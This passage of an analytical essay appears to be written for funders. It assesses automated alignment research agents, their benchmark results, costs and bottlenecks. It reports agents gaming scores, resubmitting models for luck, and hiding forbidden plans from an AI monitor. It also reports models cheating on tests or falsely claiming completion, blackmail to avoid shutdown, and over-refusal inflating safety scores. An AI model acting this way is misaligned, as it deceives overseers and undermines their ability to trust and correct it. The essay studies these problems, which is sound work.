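The AARs made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then applied the chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The original models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had no more than about 33 billion.

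The improvement was less even on the audit. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to the safest possible score. For deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though the AARs had closed more than 80% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The trained model was probably much more honest in situations like those in the benchmarks than in the new ones the auditor invented.

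The top-scoring methods also did little better than those in the middle of the ranking. On deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well in the audit as the winner (5.4 against 5.7, within the margin of error). On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method achieved 6.2 points of improvement, compared with the winner's 6.6. The researchers examined only four methods for each failure, so this is weak evidence at best. But it may mean that the later hours of a run mostly improve the score rather than the model's behaviour.

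Using several benchmarks was important. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a team of AARs that worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on another, but widened the gap by 12% on a third. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also made good progress on that benchmark and almost none on others. A funder who automates research against one benchmark should therefore expect gains that may not carry over to others.

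The methods may have made the models less useful in other ways. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone was small enough to be chance, but if the methods had no real effect, scores would fall in all ten cases only about once in a thousand tries. The coincidence is a little more likely than that because some cases share the same original model. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserve general ability, but in the revised paper they write that the methods "largely" preserve it.

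### Larger models

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve AARs worked on each model for a week, trying to improve ten aspects of safety at once, measured with Petri. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one.

More time would probably not have helped much. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the AARs found the winning version 80 hours before the end, then submitted 112 more without improving on it. They found versions with far higher safety scores, but most of these refused too many harmless requests. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring rejected version scored 48 and the best acceptable one scored 22. Without a separate check for refusals, the AARs would have produced a model that looked twice as safe largely because it refused more harmless requests.

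The most practical test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

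This is better evidence of practical value than the April trial on Sonnet 4, because the agent worked directly on the commercial model instead of transferring a method from a small one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only ten failures, far fewer than Anthropic's usual training has to address. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually undergo.

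### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the AARs with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method in detail. The research team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the AARs' methods.

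The AARs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, though, the AARs had very little to beat, because no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, they took an average of 8.6 hours.

The people could not run experiments, so a small mistake could leave their method with a zero on a benchmark. An AAR that made the same mistake could see the score, fix the problem and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AARs find promising methods and people refine them. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas.

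The AARs' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error shifted each score by about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high by luck. The hidden benchmark and the audit show that the improvement was real, but the comparison with people used the ordinary scores, which this kind of luck inflates.

Anthropic's announcement reports that, on deception, the AARs closed 85% of the gap, while six people's ideas closed 20% on average. It also says that the AARs' best method was 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. Both methods were based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. So a good researcher working alone for a day, with no feedback, came fairly close to the AARs.

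A more informative study would let people run experiments too, with the same feedback and the same number of attempts. It could also compare the human ideas with the first method each AAR proposed. These comparisons would show how much of the AARs' advantage comes from better ideas and how much from being able to try 150 of them.

### Whether human directions helped

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said that people's only meaningful role in the April study was setting research directions. That leaves out a lot of work, since people also built the tests and removed many of the shortcuts agents could have used to pass them. The newsletter also raised the question of whether the agents would soon be able to choose directions themselves.

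The August study tested fairly directly whether starting from human ideas helps AARs. In 30 new runs, the AARs started from one of the human ideas and were told to implement it faithfully before changing it. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, each of the five AARs in a team started from a different human idea. This made the early methods more varied, but the variety disappeared after about 20 attempts and the final scores were no better.

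In April, by contrast, different starting points had helped a lot. One likely reason for the difference is that the August agents began by surveying the literature, which already contained many human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. The August agents also ran on a newer model, and a specific human idea may help an agent less than a vague suggestion that leaves it more freedom. The August result therefore suggests that AARs can do without a researcher's personal guidance on a well-studied problem, but not that they could have managed without earlier human research.

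People still seem to matter more on less well-defined work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in late October, examined how people and AI agents work together to create new benchmarks. It found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with the August result, because someone inventing a benchmark does not yet have a score to improve.

### Attempts to game the scoring

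In both studies, some agents looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Another ran the computer code it was supposed to judge and read the result. Agents also picked out lucky runs and used the scoring server to learn some of the correct answers. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but agents found new tricks after the old ones were blocked.

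The August study had much stronger safeguards. The AARs submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and the operating system prevented them from reading the hidden test data. An AI monitor also read the record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agent's reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In most of these, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In a few, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a method that the study reported.

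The true number may be higher, because the monitor can only count the cheating it detects. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable than the agents' own model, screened the records first, and Opus 4.8 reviewed only those it flagged. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but says this may not be true of future models. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents do not locate this kind of cheating in research well enough.

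### What an hour of research cost

The April agents cost about $22 an hour each, or $18,000 in total, for Claude usage and training runs. In August, Claude usage cost about $4 an hour per agent, but that excludes GPUs, so it is not comparable with the April figure. The human participants in August received $150 an hour.

Even so, the August agents were cheap. A team of five working for the full 48 hours used 240 agent-hours, or $960 worth of Claude. Seven such teams, one for each failure that people also worked on, would cost at most $6,720. At $150 an hour, the 30 human ideas would cost up to $36,000, since each took up to eight hours. The costs were much closer in April. At the same hourly rate, the two researchers' 112 hours would have cost $16,800, almost as much as the agents, but the agents got a far better result.

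Computing costs matter much more with larger models. In a typical August run, 150 attempts at 30 minutes each took about 75 GPU-hours of training. In the week-long runs, each of the 12 AARs had eight GPUs, or about 16,000 GPU-hours in total per model. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $32,000, compared with about $8,000 for Claude at the August rate.

Running many agents at once can be expensive even at low hourly prices. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to run more than 40 agents around the clock at the April rate. A safety charity could afford that for a short project, but few could afford it for every researcher.

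### Results from other groups

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either study, although Anthropic has released the code for both. Other researchers who ran similar experiments several times found that separate runs converged on the same strategies and kinds of failure. This is mildly encouraging for reproducing the results, but it also means running more copies may produce fewer new ideas than expected.

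Some groups have begun to extend the work. *ReSI* (October 2026) cites the August study as a motivation for using automated experiments to find safety training that targets a particular model's weaknesses. It repeats this over several rounds, and each update must pass a fixed test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do interpretability research with sparse autoencoders, including choosing features that researchers can use to change a model's behaviour. This is a step towards automating an agenda that has had few clear metrics, though features that are easy to interpret are not always useful for changing behaviour.

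OpenAI's results from AI research in general, not just alignment, also suggest that agents do best on clearly defined tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this system could also work on alignment.

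Without human help, OpenAI's agents are less reliable. Udinmwen reports that they complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if a computer can quickly identify the failures, but much of the time saved is lost if a person has to check every result.

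### Agendas that a benchmark can score

The main criticism of automated alignment research concerns work that these studies left out. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at UK AISI argue that much of alignment consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents working on such tasks could produce a convincing but wrong case that a model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and chose their ten failures partly to avoid it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) similarly classes the April study as long but "verifier-scored", a separate category from open-ended research.

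The two Anthropic studies are therefore good evidence about agendas whose progress benchmarks can measure, such as making models more resistant to jailbreaks or less sycophantic. A funder can now test a hundred variations of an idea on such an agenda in two days, for the price of a few hours of a researcher's time plus some computing. The evidence is strongest for agendas with several independent benchmarks, a hidden test, a check for harm to the model's other abilities, and experiments short enough to repeat many times.

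Most of these agendas are close to ordinary machine learning, and the conference papers show that many researchers already work on them without grants. Automation is therefore most useful where the shortage of people is probably mildest. Debate's main open problem, obfuscated arguments, is hard to study with today's models. Applications of singular learning theory need new mathematics. AI agents can now produce important proofs, and a computer can check the proofs but not whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system.

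A funder could help AARs work on some neglected agendas by paying for better tests. In AI control, for example, one team can build a model that tries to cause harm while another tries to stop it, and the rate of successful attacks gives a score. Chen and colleagues suggest that AARs could use such tests to find stronger safeguards. They also propose tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic benchmark. Someone would still have to discover each failure, but if the tools work, AARs could start working on it soon afterward.

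## Which delays remain when research labour is cheap

Even if AI agents can run most of an agenda's experiments for a few thousand dollars, a funder may not be able to expand it in weeks instead of years. Research is only one of the five steps in the lag, and some parts of the research do not go faster with more workers.

### Amdahl's law and the 4.75-year lag

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that making one part of a task faster has a limited effect, because the other parts still take as long as before. If a share f of the work goes m times faster, the whole task speeds up by

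speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

If agents do 70% of the research work ten times faster and people do the other 30% at their old speed, research goes 1 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 2.7 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast agents would make research only 3.3 times faster.

In the earlier example, this cuts the two-year research step to about nine months:

| Case | Recognition and funding | Staffing | Research | Adoption | Total (years) |
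|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Research 2.7 times faster | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Research takes no time at all | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Research 2.7 times faster and little hiring | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

If only the research gets faster, the agenda still misses a three-year deadline by six months. Cutting the staffing step from 1.5 years to 0.25 saves almost exactly as much time as the faster research does, and brings the total to 2.2 years. But that cut assumes the organisation needs only a few new people to direct the agents and finds them within three months. They would have to be good at choosing problems and judging results, and employers already find such researchers the hardest to hire. The 2.2-year estimate is therefore optimistic unless the agenda already has its senior staff.

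Nobody has good measurements of f and m for alignment research. *Alignment is not solved*, by Jan Leike of Anthropic, mentions an informal poll in which managers of alignment teams, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. This implies that the assistants made each remaining person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. A year later, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cited informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly twelvefold gain. The two figures measure different things, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the tools have clearly improved a lot.

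Leike also thinks that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his field's research time. If these decisions take 10% of it and agents do the rest of the research ten times faster, research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster and the lag falls to 3.1 years. That is still slightly too long, because most of the remaining lag is not research time.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they probably won't. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in its code output by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote a post on this figure. In the discussion, one reader calculated that code output could at most have doubled if researchers used to spend half their time on things other than code and each piece of code still needed as much of that other work. So researchers must have changed what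 they write code for. Another explanation in the discussion was that they now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. In that case, progress has risen much less than eightfold.

### Steps that must follow one another

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of aligning advanced AI, argued that some alignment research cannot be done in parallel. To build a new theory, someone often has to understand one idea thoroughly before they can see the next. Soares was objecting to researchers who excuse work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it also helps alignment. If the alignment work it helps can be done in parallel, more people could have done it later anyway. But speeding up AI permanently reduces the time available for research that must be done in sequence.

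If a theory needs five successive steps of six months each, it takes two and a half years whether ten people work on it or a thousand. Ord called this serial depth.

The best reply is that AI can shorten each step, which hiring cannot. Cotra compares a tenfold gain from AI to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired. AI agents might finish a six-month step in weeks if it consists mostly of reading, calculating and writing code.

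Agents can't shorten a step that consists mostly of waiting for a computer. The automated researchers in Anthropic's August study trained each small model in about 30 minutes, so they could make many attempts a day and learn from each one before starting the next. If an experiment needs a two-month training run, ten attempts in a row take 20 months. Running all ten at once takes two months, but then no attempt can build on the results of another.

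Some work, such as testing debates too long for today's systems, also has to wait for better models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers have three ways to "buy the future". They can study the most advanced models available, design small experiments that reproduce a problem they expect later, or write down a mathematical model of superintelligence and reason about it. The mathematical work depends most on steps that must be done in sequence, but researchers can start it now. Theory is therefore a better candidate for early funding than experiments that will be easier on next year's models.

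### Crowding

When many researchers work on the same problem, they duplicate each other's work and the easiest results go first. Economists often describe this crowding with the formula

output ∝ L^λ

where L is the amount of research labour and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, ten times the labour produces ten times the output. At λ = 0.5 it produces only about 3.2 times as much. Putting 3.2 instead of 10 into Amdahl's law, again with f = 0.7, makes research 1.9 times faster instead of 2.7, and the lag comes to 3.8 years instead of 3.5.

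In very large fields, good new ideas may also get less attention. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that publish more papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new papers rarely join the most-cited ones. Chu and Evans suggest that this happens because overwhelmed readers fall back on work everyone knows.

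Citations are an imperfect measure of progress, and AI safety still publishes far fewer papers than the fields where this effect is strongest. But AI agents could produce papers much faster than people can read them, so the field could run into this problem without hiring anyone.

Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they tend to converge on the same methods, as Anthropic's agents did when working on sycophancy.

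Crowding is a reason to spread cheap labour over many agendas. At λ = 0.5, output is the square root of the number of workers, so a hundred workers on one agenda produce 10 units. If they split evenly over four equally promising agendas, each group of 25 produces 5 units, for a total of 20. The gain disappears if the other three agendas are bad, so the funder still needs to know which agendas are promising.

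### Computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and agents need more of it just to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same computing power, progress is about 3.5 times faster. If computing power also triples, progress is 5.8 times faster. These estimates may already include some of the crowding effect, so multiplying the two penalties together would probably be too pessimistic.

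The exponents describe research that makes models more capable. They are probably about right for safety research that trains models and too pessimistic for theory. Computing already accounts for most of the cost of some automated safety work. In Anthropic's week-long runs on larger models, for example, making the agents free would have cut the estimated bill by only 20%.

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from very successful automation, which its founders say "means lots of tokens" (the units in which companies charge for AI use). A small group that saves on salaries may spend more on computing.

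### Checking the results

A developer can't safely use a result that nobody has checked. If checking a piece of research takes people a fifth as long as doing it themselves, research can go at most five times faster, however fast the agents are.

Checking may also fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps decide whether the next one is safe. The plan's final product is an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. Researchers can't test this by giving the model a real opportunity to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.

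The paper gives several reasons why this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The amount of AI-generated research could push reviewers to read too quickly, and some arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

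Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Both models date from the first half of 2026. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as agents take on work that is more difficult to verify.

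Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose ten papers each report that a new model is safe, and each had a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If the odds of scheming were even beforehand, ten independent papers would reduce the chance that the model is scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is also a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would have reported "safe" whatever the truth, the chance of scheming is still about 17%. These numbers are invented, but agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are quite likely to share assumptions.

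In most sciences, later experiments gradually expose such errors. In alignment, a company might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous model.

Leike is more optimistic, because researchers can already measure progress in many areas. They can score weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, the alignment of commercial models by automated audits, and AI control by automated attacks. Elsewhere, they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and fix it whenever the agents find a loophole. Leike adds that people only need to build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align superintelligence themselves. They should be able to understand the model's work, since it is in their own field.

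Leike admits that Anthropic has made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, although his team spent much of 2025 on them. A reader who replied to his post points out that research involves small judgement calls throughout a project. An agent that writes code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't just check a few important decisions. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, but copies of the same model may repeat the same mistake.

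So far, the evidence supports Leike's view for problems that several independent tests can measure. But people have to keep renewing the tests. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to select new benchmark tasks for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models.

Resolution proposes proofs as another filter. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which automated research to pursue. Irving thinks theory could be easier to automate than experimental work because a proof is either valid or not. Proofs and experiments also tend to miss different errors. If each independently misses 20% of wrong ideas, 4% get past both. However, Resolution's proofs will concern simplified models of AI, so even a correct one can't replace an experiment. The founders also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics,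 and they are not confident that automation will work in time.

### Judgement about what to try

Epoch AI has tested how well models do the kind of work its own staff do. The October version of the test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standard Epoch AI expects of people.

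In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to use models to judge research.

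But if the tasks and grading stayed the same, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, to Claude Fable 5.2's average of 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks, so a funder choosing a model to do research can't rely on those benchmarks alone. A model that meets 82% of the requirements may still produce nothing that an employer would accept without corrections.

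Agents did worse when Epoch AI asked them to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could match a training method from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chips, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the method's improvement. This is an early result with a single target method. In Anthropic's alignment studies, by contrast, the August agents could start from a large literature on each problem.

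Leike suggests making up for models' poor judgement by letting them try many things and keeping what works. Whether that is practical depends on the price of each attempt. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas succeeds, compared with one in 50 of an agent's. If a test costs $200, a success costs the researcher $1,000 and the agent $10,000, which many funders could accept. If a test costs $100,000, a success costs the researcher $500,000 and the agent $5 million. Judgement therefore matters most for large experiments, which are also the ones most like real AI development.

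This delay could shrink soon. Irving expects companies to collect more and more data on tasks without clear answers, and he doubts that models are years worse at these tasks than at tasks a computer can check. He regrets that nobody seems to publish a good measure of that gap.

### Access to the newest models and adoption by developers

Outside groups may not get the best AI labour when they need it most. Resolution's founders expect companies to keep some of their most advanced models from wide release for significant periods. An outside group with strong security may still not get access, because the company may also need someone else's permission to share such a model. If outsiders always get models six months late, they can't use the models from the last six months before the deadline, when AI labour should be most productive.

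Developers also have to adopt the results, which can be quick inside a company. Leike describes how Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment, such as models blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. The company added some new training data, and the problem fell to almost zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months after Claude Sonnet 4. Half a year is therefore a reasonable or even pessimistic estimate for adoption when the developer's own team finds a simple fix.

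An outside theory group's work has to go through more steps before companies can use it. Irving hopes Resolution can show companies, with a proof or a small experiment, that one training algorithm fails and another works. The companies would then have to reproduce the result on their own systems, most of which outsiders can't see, and do the final tuning.

The algorithms that succeed at alignment could also be slower than the ones that fail, according to Irving. He suggests that companies might accept a method that is two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but would find this hard in an all-out race. Even a little pressure from governments could be enough to make them accept it. More research might eventually make the method faster, but until then adoption depends on a decision by a company or a government.

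### Faster AI progress also shortens the deadline

The agents that speed up safety research also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 employees.

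Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power. If he is right, some of the acceleration depends on buying chips, which takes money and time. That would make further acceleration somewhat harder, but it wouldn't change the size of the acceleration so far.

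Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times as much research labour. Better software is only one source of progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times faster. If labour and computing power matter equally for improving software, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. She raises the estimate to ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The same reasoning applies to safety research that depends on large experiments, so a safety team with ten times the labour might go only two or three times faster.

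For a funder, the effect on the deadline could cancel much of what automation saves. Take a deadline that is three years away at the old pace of progress:

| Pace of AI progress | Years until the deadline | Is a 2.2-year lag short enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old pace | 2.7 | Yes |
| 1.4 times | 2.1 | Just too long |
| 2 times | 1.5 | No |
| 2.9 times | 1.0 | No |

Many forecasts already include some acceleration, so it would be wrong to halve every published timeline. Irving's estimate of two to three years, for example, assumes that progress may keep speeding up. But progress could also be faster than the table suggests. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops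 better AI by itself, less than a year away. Cotra says that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Extrapolating from one company's results on well-defined tasks is risky, especially since models still do badly on Epoch AI's open-ended tasks.

In the example, recognition, funding and adoption alone take 1.25 years. If the deadline is a year away, an agenda that funders haven't yet noticed will miss it even with automated research. These steps depend on meetings, contracts and release schedules, so when AI progress speeds up, AI advances further before they are finished. If the pace doubles, AI advances as much during a five-month grant round as it previously did in ten months.

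### Waiting until AI labour is cheap

Some people conclude that funders should save their money until agents can do the research for much less. Suppose an experiment will cost a tenth as much in a year. A funder who waits can then buy ten times as many experiments, so waiting is better on average if the chance of still having time to use the results is above 10%. This is a strong argument for a project such as trying 150 ways to reduce sycophancy.

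The case for waiting until research labour is cheap is much weaker for work that agents need before they can start. Someone has to build the tests, find out which problems matter and persuade developers to share their models. People also need practice with the agents. Irving says that everyone, including himself, is still learning how to use current models well, and that this would continue for years even if the models stopped improving. A funder who hires a team only once labour is cheap will spend the first months after that on recruitment and training.

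The period of cheap research labour could also be short. Leike warns that if AI research speeds up enough, there may be little time left to work out how to align superintelligence. Agents may make writing code cheaper while competition raises chip prices and senior researchers' salaries. A funder could therefore postpone routine experiments and pay now for tests, theory and experienced staff.

In their 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk paper, which favours spending more now, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer tried to calculate the best timing for spending. In their model, funders invest their money and spend some of it each year on research and on influence over AI development. Research and influence build up over time but also lose some of their value, and the chance that advanced AI goes well depends on how much of each exists when that AI arrives.

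They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They put the actual rate at 3% at most. In most cases, the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the investment returns, so timing made a modest difference in the model.

Cook and Corlouer chose their inputs before agents could run experiments, so their results are out of date. A new version would need separate prices for routine experiments, computing power and senior staff, since these may move in different directions. It would also need today's shorter timelines, which affect the results in the opposite direction from cheap labour. A funder who spends everything evenly over three years spends a third of the original capital each year, which is already close to the top of Cook and Corlouer's range.
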